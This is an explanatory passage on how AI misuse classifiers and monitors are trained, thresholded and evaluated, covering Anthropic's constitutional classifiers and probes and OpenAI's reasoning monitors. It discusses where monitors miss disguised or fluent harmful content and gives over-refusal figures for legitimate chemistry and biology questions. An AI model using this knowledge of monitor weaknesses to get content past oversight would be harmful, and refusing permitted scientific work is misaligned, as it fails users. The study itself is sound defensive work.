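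*HaloGuard 1.0* separates harmless examples into two kinds, which correspond roughly to Anthropic's harmless list and its benign pool. About 48% of all examples are harmless texts close to a particular harmful category, included to prevent wrong flags at the boundary, such as a block on a question about biosafety rules. Another 17% are everyday texts, included to prevent wrong flags on ordinary requests with an unusual format or an aggressive tone. Some of these everyday texts, such as harmless role-play, are designed to resemble suspicious ones.

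On seven public benchmarks of general safety, none of them devoted to biology, the smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The report gives the larger model's rate of wrong flags as 3.5% in some places and 4.7% in another. Astroware compared its finished models with those of other developers and did not train a version without the pairs. The results therefore do not show how much the pairing contributed.

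The company also reviewed 1,420 of its classifier's apparent errors and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. For harmful prompts that the classifier seemed to have missed, the figure was 77%. One of these was a request for a plan for world domination, which the benchmark labels as harmful but Astroware considers an obvious joke. Since Astroware judged the cases by its own constitution, the corrected scores favour its model. But the review illustrates how much a label depends on the policy behind it, so a developer who uses data labelled elsewhere also adopts the labellers' judgements.

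### Labelled documents for a pretraining filter

Anthropic faced the same shortage of labels in a different project. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the text on which a model first learns language. A classifier scored each document, and the team discarded those above a threshold. Models trained from scratch on the remaining text scored 30.8% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, down from 33.7% without filtering. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the margin over guessing by a third. The team found no significant loss on its tests of harmless abilities.

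Chen and colleagues needed labelled documents to choose among possible classifiers. None existed, so they created some from two existing sets of exam questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its answers became the harmless documents. A helpful-only version of the same model answered questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for weapons, and its answers became the harmful ones. The labels therefore came from the question sets rather than from rules in a constitution.

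Two classifiers did best on these documents. A large general model that received the constitution in its instructions reached an F1 score of 0.96, where F1 combines precision and recall in one number and 1 is perfect. A small model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on all the training text, so the team tried using it to recheck what the small model had flagged.

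The second check made the filter worse on real documents. Filtering with the small classifier alone had reduced the models' scores on the test of hazardous knowledge, but models trained on text filtered in both steps scored slightly higher than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones they had used to rank the classifiers. They also suspect that a written definition of harm misses distinctions that a model can learn from examples.

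The team's test documents may have added to the problem, because different versions of Claude wrote the harmful and harmless ones in answer to different sets of questions. Any difference in style between the two versions, or between the two sets of questions, would help a classifier tell the groups apart without detecting content about weapons. The team read samples of the real documents that the filter had flagged and found them correctly flagged, but this check cannot reveal harmful documents that the filter missed.

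### Accidental features of synthetic text

A classifier learns whatever separates the two labels in its training data. If the restricted examples happen to be longer or more formal than the allowed ones, or contain more numbered steps, it may learn length, tone or layout instead of content. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A classifier that has learned a shortcut can do very well on synthetic test data, which contain the same pattern, and then fail in real use.

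A classifier can learn shortcuts from synthetic text because one model, or a few, wrote all of it. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes such prompts as too clean, with uniform grammar and requests that are more explicit than real ones. Astroware therefore gives the writing model a real prompt as a pattern for length, tone and vocabulary, and uses similar patterns for both texts in a pair. It also allows for language models' tendency to write longer texts than requested. When engineers change the format of the examples or wrap them in a role-play, they do so for harmful and harmless texts alike, so that the classifier can't use these changes to predict the label.

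An early version of Astroware's training data included translations of harmful requests but not of harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat text in a non-Latin script as unsafe, and it flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware then translated both the harmful and the harmless request in each pair.

The correction worked for some languages and not for others. In the company's table of results by language group, the smaller model wrongly flags 22.5% of safe prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, against 22.1% in English. By that comparison, the script no longer makes much difference. In the text of the report, the company instead compares the 22.5% with an English rate of 4.3% from its other benchmarks, and concludes that the fix is only partial. The rate is 68.5% for the languages of India and Nepal and 62.7% for those of Southeast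 Asia, far too high by either comparison.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes these two failures partly to a small share of harmful examples in the languages concerned, but its own figures do not support this. Harmful texts make up 28.7% of the examples in the Indian and Nepali group and 30.1% in the Southeast Asian group, but only 25.4% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the classifier does much better. The cause may be the quality of the translations or the underlying model's ability in these languages, and it would take further experiments to separate the two.

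Engineers can look for shortcuts in the training data before they train the real classifier. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a test for synthetic legal documents that a model has to route to the right office. They train a simple classifier that sees only surface features, such as a document's length or whether it contains a certain phrase. If this classifier can predict the labels, the data contains shortcuts.

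Antunes and colleagues compare a classifier's accuracy with chance to decide whether a feature such as length predicts the label. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of restricted and allowed texts, and a classifier that sees only their length gets 70% right. The engineer shuffles the labels at random, retrains the classifier, and repeats this many times. If the shuffled versions all score between 46% and 54%, length does predict the label, and someone has to rewrite the texts. Antunes and colleagues also plant an obvious giveaway to confirm that the test finds it, because otherwise finding no giveaway might only mean that the test is too weak.

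Some surface features are legitimately informative. Under a biology policy, for example, naming a tightly regulated virus may rightly raise a request's score. For such cases, Antunes and colleagues compare only documents that share the feature. Among texts that all name the same virus, the label should be predictable from the full text but not from length or format.

Splitting related examples between the training and test sets can hide a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. If a harmful example is in the training set and its harmless counterpart is in the test set, the classifier may do well on the counterpart because the topic appeared in training. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore keeps each original text, its counterpart, and all their variations and translations in the same set. Antunes and colleagues divide the themes, phrases and templates before any document is written.

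Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 attack attempts that used only kinds of variation absent from the training data. A classifier that had merely memorised the familiar variations should do worse on these. Input classifiers did do worse, though the gap was smaller for those built on larger models. Output classifiers unexpectedly did better. Sharma and colleagues give two possible reasons. The new variations altered the queries, so the answers were not really unfamiliar. Some variations also made the main model answer badly, and clumsy answers may have looked more suspicious to the classifier. If the second explanation is right, the output classifier was partly responding to the quality of the writing, and a fluent answer with the same content would be harder for it to catch.

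## Training the classifiers and choosing when they block

Sharma and colleagues made both classifiers by fine-tuning language models on the labelled examples. They trained the two differently because the output classifier has to score an answer before it is finished.

### The input classifier

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Sharma and colleagues framed classification as next-token prediction. They put the user's input in a template with a description of the restricted content, a question about whether the conversation contains any, and the start of a reply that should continue with "harmful" or "not harmful". Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer that matches the label. When the classifier is in use, the probability it assigns to "harmful" can serve as its score.

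The template for chemical weapons describes the restricted content only as information that could be useful for causing widespread harm with such weapons. It leaves out the constitution's long lists of harmful and harmless topics, so the classifier has to learn from the training examples how to tell the two apart. If the examples misrepresent a rule, the template has no detail that would correct the error.

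Under the template, the classifier should also flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or private language, even if the message has nothing to do with chemistry, because the output classifier sees only the model's answer and may be unable to interpret it. Someone who wants help with a harmless cipher puzzle can therefore trigger a chemical weapons classifier.

The starting model also affects how well a classifier works. Sharma and colleagues compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the one trained only to predict text made the best classifier. The other two had further training, one to be helpful and harmless and the other only to be helpful. They suggest that a model with safety training already has a notion of harm, so it may treat all discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution restricts only chemical weapons. For the same reason, a model trained to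 be cautious about virology in general would presumably be a poor starting point for a biology classifier.

### The output classifier

Chatbots display an answer as they write it, so a check at the end would come too late. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. Sharma and colleagues produced these scores by adding a value head, a small extra layer that converts the model's internal activity at each token into one number. They tested both the value head and next-token prediction on inputs and outputs. Next-token prediction did better each time, probably because it is closer to what the model was already trained to do. The gap was smaller for outputs, and they chose the value head there because it made streaming simpler to build.

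Each training answer has a single label for the whole text, but the classifier has to make a prediction from every unfinished part of it. For an answer of T tokens, training tries to minimise the following quantity, called the loss:

L = λ · NTP + BCE(y, p(1)) + BCE(y, p(2)) + … + BCE(y, p(T))

- y is the label: 1 if the complete answer is restricted and 0 if it is allowed.
- p(k) is the classifier's estimate, from the first k tokens alone, of the probability that the complete answer is restricted.
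- BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong estimate. It equals −log p(k) for a restricted answer and −log(1 − p(k)) for an allowed one. For a restricted answer, an estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.30.
- NTP is the ordinary language-model loss for predicting the next token of the same text. It acts as a brake on overfitting, by making the model keep its general command of language while it learns to classify.
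- λ is a number chosen by the developer that sets how much the NTP term counts.

The simplest choice for p(k) is the classifier's score at token k. Each token then contributes to training separately, which keeps training stable but does not match how the system works in use. Once a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer, and a lower score at the next token cannot reverse that decision.

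The alternative is to use the running maximum, the highest score so far. Suppose a classifier gives four successive tokens the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. The running maximum is 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. If the answer is harmless, training penalizes the high third score again at the fourth token, which is appropriate because that score alone would have ended the conversation in use. If the answer is restricted, the low fourth score adds no extra penalty, because the system would already have stopped. Sharma and colleagues found that training on the running maximum improved performance.

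It also made training less stable, because only the highest-scoring token affects how the software adjusts the classifier. Early in training, when scores are nearly random, that token may be one that happens to score high for no good reason. Sharma and colleagues therefore change from one method to the other gradually:

p(k) = (1 − ω) · (score at token k) + ω · (running maximum up to token k)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, the fourth token in the example would count as 0.55, midway between 0.3 and 0.8.

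A classifier can flag a harmful answer too late, after the user has already seen harmful information. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to disguised requests, of which their system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token that crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the part a user would have seen. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, that part already contained harmful information. In an earlier prototype, a programming error also delayed blocking, letting up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

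### Choosing the threshold

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of an input threshold and an output threshold. From those that kept false positives below set limits, they chose the combination that caught the most attacks in their test collection. They used harmless requests from two public datasets: WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring how often models refuse requests they should answer. There were three limits:

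- on WildChat conversations with several turns, the system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more than Claude did without classifiers;
- on WildChat conversations with a single turn, it could wrongly refuse at most 5%;
- on OR-Bench, it could refuse at most 5 points more than Claude did without classifiers.

The table applies these limits to four combinations with invented results.

| Input threshold | Output threshold | Attacks caught | Several turns (limit 0.5) | Single turn (limit 5) | OR-Bench (limit 5) |
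|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 97% | 0.9 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 94% | 0.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The top two rows break at least one limit. The third row catches more attacks than the fourth, so the developer would use an input threshold of 0.5 and an output threshold of 0.3. If the OR-Bench limit were 6 points instead of 5, the developer would choose the second row.

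Google DeepMind's researchers used a different method for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary harmless traffic. If a false positive counted ten times as much as a missed attack, the developer would accept a rise of up to ten percentage points in missed attacks to reduce false positives by one point. Fixed limits guarantee that refusals on the chosen datasets stay below a set level, but the developer will let refusals rise to that level even if the last few catch hardly any more attacks.

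Kramár and colleagues also chose their thresholds using data separate from their test set. Sharma and colleagues describe only one collection of attacks for both choosing thresholds and testing, so their reported detection rate may be too high. The effect is probably small, because they had only two thresholds to choose and thousands of attacks.

### What the policy text leaves undecided

A constitution lists what is restricted, but not how many harmless questions the developer is willing to block to stop one more restricted answer, so readers could not derive a limit of 0.5 points or 5% from it. Setting that limit is a policy decision that changes what people can ask. If a question about growing a virus for a vaccine scores 0.4, it is answered at a threshold of 0.5 but refused at 0.3, under the same rules.

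Anthropic has made this decision very differently at different times. For its 2025 prototype, it gave catching attacks much higher priority than avoiding refusals. For the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it generally set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In mid-2026, it moved back toward blocking more with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and a minor jailbreak may expose only harmless material.

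The biology safeguards on Fable 5 have the same kind of margin, which Anthropic narrowed in August 2026. A developer can create such a margin by lowering the threshold or by labelling nearby harmless examples as restricted. Anthropic does not say how much it relied on each.

The choice of harmless data is also a policy decision, because it determines how much each group of users affects the measured refusal rate. Suppose 1% of the conversations in a harmless dataset concern biology, and a classifier blocks one in ten of those and nothing else. Its overall refusal rate is 0.1%, which would satisfy the limit in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but biologists would find the model hard to use. Applying the same limit to a sample of only harmless biology questions would rule this classifier out.

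A classifier's false positive rate can differ considerably even between two general collections of conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers to flag 1% of harmless requests from WildChat. At those thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection. When the thresholds were set to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M instead, the classifiers flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. A reported false positive rate is therefore incomplete without the name of the dataset.

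The difference can be much greater on harmless requests that share a topic with harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests to test classifiers that rely on a model's internal activity. With thresholds carried over from other data, the main classifiers blocked most of the harmless requests. Some alternatives blocked fewer but missed many harmful requests. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, so these results do not estimate how often ordinary users would be blocked. However, a biologist's questions may resemble the pairs more than they resemble ordinary traffic.

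### Refusals and cost in 2025

Sharma and colleagues report three refusal figures, for three systems, and they are easy to confuse.

Anthropic built the prototype to find out whether people it recruited as attackers could get past it. The prototype used classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, with a design and thresholds that favoured robustness. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for it to be deployed.

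An improved version, which covered the same four kinds of weapon, had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. It also stopped more of a sample of attacks people had tried on the prototype, so a looser threshold alone cannot explain the improvement. But those attackers had been working against the prototype, and they might have done better against the new version if they could have adapted to it.

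The third system, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points compared with Claude alone. This was 19 more conversations in a random sample of 5,000, and Sharma and colleagues note in their announcement that the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.38 points measure only the increase in refusals, whereas the 44% measures all refusals. The figure also comes from a much narrower policy, so it is weak evidence of how many refusals a biology classifier would add.

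Sharma and colleagues made many changes at once between the prototype and the later systems. They enlarged the list of harmless topics, used more training data with more kinds of variation, chose better training settings, recalibrated the thresholds and replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Haiku. For the chemical system, they also wrote a new constitution and left out the machine-generated attacks. They tested some changes separately, including the harmless list and the amount of data, but they measured how many attacks each classifier caught at a fixed false-positive rate, so the results do not show how much each change contributed to the fall from 44% to 1.74%.

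Refusals were far more common in chemistry, the field the classifiers covered. The chemical weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Neither test is about weapons. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited expertise of a small model, and found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions while catching the same share of attacks.

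The team also used a language model to find WildChat conversations from ordinary users that were almost certainly about chemistry, and sampled 1,000 of them. Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The classifiers' share is about nine times the 0.38-point rise on general traffic, though the two samples come from different services. If each question had an independent 3.4% chance of being blocked, someone who asked 20 would have about an even chance of at least one block. Anthropic has not published equivalent figures for biology.

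The chemical system added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from 1,000 real exchanges and Anthropic's prices for each size of model. The average input was 19,323 tokens and the average answer only 607, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the text the two classifiers checked. They also assumed that the system stores the template instead of reprocessing it each time. The figure would be different for a service with shorter inputs or longer answers.

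### Precision when harmful requests are rare

A short formula gives the precision for any share of restricted requests. If r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the share of conversations that are restricted, then

precision = r·b ÷ (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a developer checks one million conversations, 100 of them restricted, with a classifier that has 95% recall. The classifier flags 95 of those 100. The next table shows what happens to the other 999,900 conversations at the rates in Anthropic's papers. The figure of 100 is invented because no developer has published the real number.

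| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 439,956 | 0.02% |
| 1.74% | 17,398 | 0.5% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |

At a false positive rate of 0.38%, about 40 of every 41 flags would be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could flag only one harmless conversation in about 10,500. Precision also depends heavily on the number of restricted conversations. If there were 1,000 in the million instead of 100, the same classifier's precision at the 0.05% rate would rise from 16% to 66%.

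The table holds recall at 95% to isolate the effect of false positives. A real classifier's recall would change with its threshold. The 95% that Sharma and colleagues report is for disguised requests about chemical weapons, so recall on plainly worded biology requests could be higher or lower.

How much precision a developer needs depends on what happens after a flag. If the user just gets an answer from a less capable model, a developer may accept dozens of wrong flags for each correct one. A system that banned accounts after a single flag would punish mostly innocent people at every rate in the table, which is one reason to have people review accounts before acting.

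### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, describes Anthropic's second design, which replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. This model first evaluates the user's request alone, then evaluates the answer together with the request while the main model is still writing the answer. An answer that looks harmless by itself may be plainly restricted when read with the request.

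*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that an ordinary input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so the exchange classifier needed no new kind of training. The input classifier had been trained on synthetic examples from a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Using it on whole exchanges took about 50% more compute than running the older pair of classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers, which a smaller model had done before.

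To reduce compute, Anthropic put a lightweight classifier in front of the one that takes more compute. The first classifier checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, about 10% of traffic in the version without probes. It can tolerate many false alarms because its flags lead to a second check, not a refusal. Anthropic set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and applied the limit on refusals of harmless requests to the second classifier. The first stage of OpenAI's two-stage system instead checks whether the text concerns biology at all.

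In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. As the main model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each layer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The main model has already computed the numbers, so the probe adds very little computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a medium-sized open model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier.

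Anthropic trained the probe on the same exchanges as the other classifiers, with soft labels from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4. Each label describes a whole exchange, which causes a problem because the probe scores every token. For example, two answers might open with the same general account of how vaccines work, but one continues into restricted detail and the other stays general, so their labels differ. An ordinary loss pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though it is harmless in both.

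Anthropic's solution is to give more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as more harmful. Each token's weight is proportional to e^z, where z is its raw score, or logit. The logit is 0 when the probe puts the probability of harm at 50% and negative when the probability is lower. If a restricted answer has one token with a logit of −4 and another with a logit of 2, the first gets about 0.2% of the weight and the second 99.8%. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even when restricted material follows. If a harmless answer contains a token that the probe confidently rates as harmful, that token gets nearly all the weight, and the penalty is large.

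The probe also averages its raw scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token cannot dominate. Combining averaging and weighting worked better for the probe than either alone, and better than the running maximum and the gradual switch to it that Sharma and colleagues had used. Anthropic reports this comparison only for probes, so a full language model might still do better with the older loss.

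When the probe's score for an exchange crosses its threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final raw score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier −2, the result is −0.35, or a probability of about 41%, so a low classifier score can outweigh a mildly high probe score. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In their two-stage system, Kramár and colleagues instead use the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and a language model for the cases in between.

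Anthropic compares four designs, with cost measured against its own rebuilt version of the 2025 system.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

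Anthropic says the final system costs roughly 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons, and the sample was too small for the increase to be statistically significant. Compared with the 0.073% for the rebuilt older system, the drop is about 32%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The figures for those designs come from the first week after each was deployed. The 0.05% comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have blocked without blocking it. Differences this small could reflect who was using Claude at the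 time.

An earlier Anthropic statement suggests a similar improvement before the final design. When it launched Sonnet 4.5, the company claimed to have cut its classifiers' false positives tenfold since first describing them and by half since launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, CyberScoop reported. A tenfold cut from 0.38% gives 0.038%, and half of 0.073% is about 0.037%, both close to the table's figures for the two intermediate designs. Anthropic did not say which systems it was comparing.

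The 0.05% is also a share of all queries, so it includes any restricted requests that the system rightly caught, and the false positive rate should be slightly lower. On scientific questions, however, the false positive rate may be much higher than average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions, without giving a number, that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, and it does not break down the 0.05% by subject.

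## Classifiers that read the policy directly

Anthropic's classifiers learn a policy from examples. A developer can instead give a language model the full policy and a conversation, and ask which policy category the conversation falls in. If the policy allows overviews of vaccine manufacturing but restricts detailed help with growing viruses, the model can compare an answer with both clauses and write out its reasons before it names a category.

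In the simplest version, the developer puts the policy in an ordinary language model's prompt. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool trained specially for this task by reinforcement learning. The model received a policy and some content, reasoned about them and chose a label, and OpenAI rewarded it when the label matched the judgment of human experts. This method still needs labelled examples, but they teach the model how to apply a written policy. The developer can later give it a policy that was not used in training.

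### The monitor for o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI put a reasoning monitor of this kind on biology and chemistry conversations in April 2025, when it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It had concluded that neither model reached its "High" capability threshold, but that both were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The monitor could block the models' responses and resembled one OpenAI already used for image generation.

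OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports one test of the monitor. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological content out of the models and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated the monitor's response to those conversations. It caught all but 4, a recall of 98.7%.

Dataconomy's *OpenAI voegt dreigingsfilter toe aan zijn slimste modellen* (2025) reported that the thousand hours of red-teaming went into developing the monitor, but OpenAI mentions the red-team conversations only as test material. If the monitor had been trained on the same 309 conversations, it would probably do better on them than on new ones.

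Even if the test was clean, it measured only how well the monitor blocks unsafe conversations. All 309 conversations were unsafe, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the system card has no figure for wrongly blocked conversations. The simulation also left out attackers who change their approach after a block. OpenAI relies on human monitoring to deal with them.

### The two stages on ChatGPT agent

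Three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology. A reasoning monitor is too expensive to run on every conversation, so OpenAI put a small, fast topical classifier in front of it that detects only whether content concerns biology. If it does, the reasoning monitor identifies which part of OpenAI's taxonomy the content belongs to, if any, which determines whether the user may see it.

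OpenAI tested the stages separately.

| Stage | What it had to distinguish | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology from everything else | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and uplifting dual-use content from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

For the topical classifier, OpenAI used prompts and answers that resembled real traffic, with synthetic labels of "biology" or "not biology". It set the threshold to catch at least 95% of the biology content. At that threshold, about 26% of what the classifier passed on had nothing to do with biology. These mistakes use extra computing time but don't block anyone. If 5% of the test content concerned biology, the classifier would have passed only about 6.5% of all content to the more compute-intensive model.

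The monitor's test was much harder. It included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. Biology experts labelled every example by hand and calibrated their judgments against one another. For every 100 restricted examples in this set, the monitor caught about 84 and wrongly flagged about 46 acceptable ones. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content, and that the system will sometimes block safe uses as a result.

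The monitor's 83.8% in July and its predecessor's 98.7% in April mostly show how much recall depends on the choice of test cases. OpenAI chose many of the July examples because they were difficult, including some that had already defeated a monitor, so the lower score does not mean that the monitor had become worse.

The table also does not show how often the monitor confuses weaponization with uplifting dual-use content, because OpenAI combined the two into one group for scoring. The monitor has to distinguish them in use. For users with trusted access, confusing them would lead to a wrongly blocked request or a dangerous answer.

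These figures describe the system as OpenAI launched it in July 2025. A month later, OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability and activated the safeguards for that level. By October, it was using Safety Reasoner on both GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI has since released much more capable models, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how well its monitors work on the newer ones.

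### Why the two recalls cannot simply be multiplied

Restricted content has to get through both stages before the system blocks it, so mistakes in the first stage add to those in the second. The share of restricted content that the system blocks is

recall of the system = a × b

where a is the share of restricted content that the topical classifier passes on, and b is the share of that passed-on content that the monitor then blocks. With the two published recalls, this gives 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804. Of 1,000 restricted texts, 40 would never reach the monitor, the monitor would miss another 156, and the system would block 804. Even a perfect monitor could not raise the total above 960.

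But the published figures are not the a and b in this formula. The topical classifier's 96% is its recall on all biology, most of which is harmless. If 100 of 10,000 biology texts were restricted, the classifier would miss 400 texts, which could include all of the restricted ones or none. Dangerous content may be easier to recognise as biology than a passing mention of a houseplant, but someone trying to avoid detection may disguise it.

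The monitor's 83.8% recall was measured on cases chosen for their difficulty, so its recall on plainly worded requests is probably higher. But the test doesn't show how it performs on the texts that get through the first stage.

The system also checks each turn at several points, so it has several chances to catch the same misuse. If three checks each caught 80% of restricted content independently, only 0.8% would get past all three. In practice the checks are not independent, since a disguise that works on one may well work on the next.

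Finally, the monitor is needed only when the main model gives an unsafe answer. OpenAI tested the agent without the monitor on challenging prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs, and 87.9% of its answers were safe. On a filtered set of borderline and high-risk prompts that resembled real traffic, 96.9% were safe. The share of dangerous requests that get a dangerous answer therefore depends on the model, both monitoring stages and the attacker's persistence. The 80% figure illustrates how errors compound, but the actual detection rate could be higher or lower.

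### Prompted and fine-tuned classifiers in Anthropic's test

Before settling on trained classifiers, Anthropic considered prompted ones and had outside organisations and individuals attack them. Sharma and colleagues say they preferred fine-tuning because it let them fix weaknesses systematically and use a smaller model.

One study compared its chemical weapons classifiers, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version received only instructions, another also had to reason step by step before giving its verdict, and the third received 32 examples from the training data. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped the most attacks, added the fewest refusals on ordinary traffic and cost the least to run.

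Fine-tuning therefore more than made up for the difference in size. Part of the cost advantage also comes from size, because Haiku is cheaper per token than Sonnet. Step-by-step reasoning made the prompted classifiers more expensive still. On a sample of real exchanges, they wrote an average of 233 tokens of reasoning about the input and 250 about the output, for a total of 483 tokens to check an average answer of 607.

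Anthropic's result is good evidence against relying on a prompt alone, but weak evidence against training a model to reason about policies, as OpenAI did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a general model that Anthropic had not trained to apply policies, whereas OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on expert judgments. Chemical weapons rules can also refer to a fixed list of chemicals, so they may suit trained classifiers better than biology rules do. Nobody has published a direct test of a trained biology classifier against a reasoning monitor under the same policy, on the same conversations and at the same false positive rate.

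### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of its approach that anyone can download, use and modify. It comes in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI built both by further training its open gpt-oss models. The user supplies a policy and the content to check, the model returns a verdict with its reasoning, and the user decides what to do with it. OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, but a developer could also supply a biology policy.

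OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models on three tests. In the first, each model received several of OpenAI's policies at once and had to classify the content correctly under every one. The other two use public collections of moderation examples. OpenAI released one in 2022, and the other, ToxicChat, consists of questions people asked an open chatbot.

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
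|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look low because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't break the scores down by policy, so readers can't calculate the error rate for a single policy.

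Training mattered more than size on this test. It added 13.8 percentage points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller, whereas the larger safeguard model beat the smaller by only 2.7. On the public sets, training added 2.5 to 4.2 points. The gain may have been larger on OpenAI's own policies because they resembled the policies used in training. The strict scoring, which magnifies small improvements, may also have contributed.

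None of the three tests is specific to biology, and OpenAI trained the safeguard models without additional biological data. A model could apply rules about insults well and still fail to recognise when a technical answer gives meaningful uplift. A developer who wants to use gpt-oss-safeguard for biology would need to test it on a separate set of expert-labelled cases.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be the better choice for complex risks. It also says the gpt-oss-safeguard models can be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content.

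The model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that do not match the policy the model received. A reviewer can use the reasoning to find a rule the model misunderstood, but cannot assume that it gives the actual reasons for the verdict.

### Cost, speed, consistency and revision

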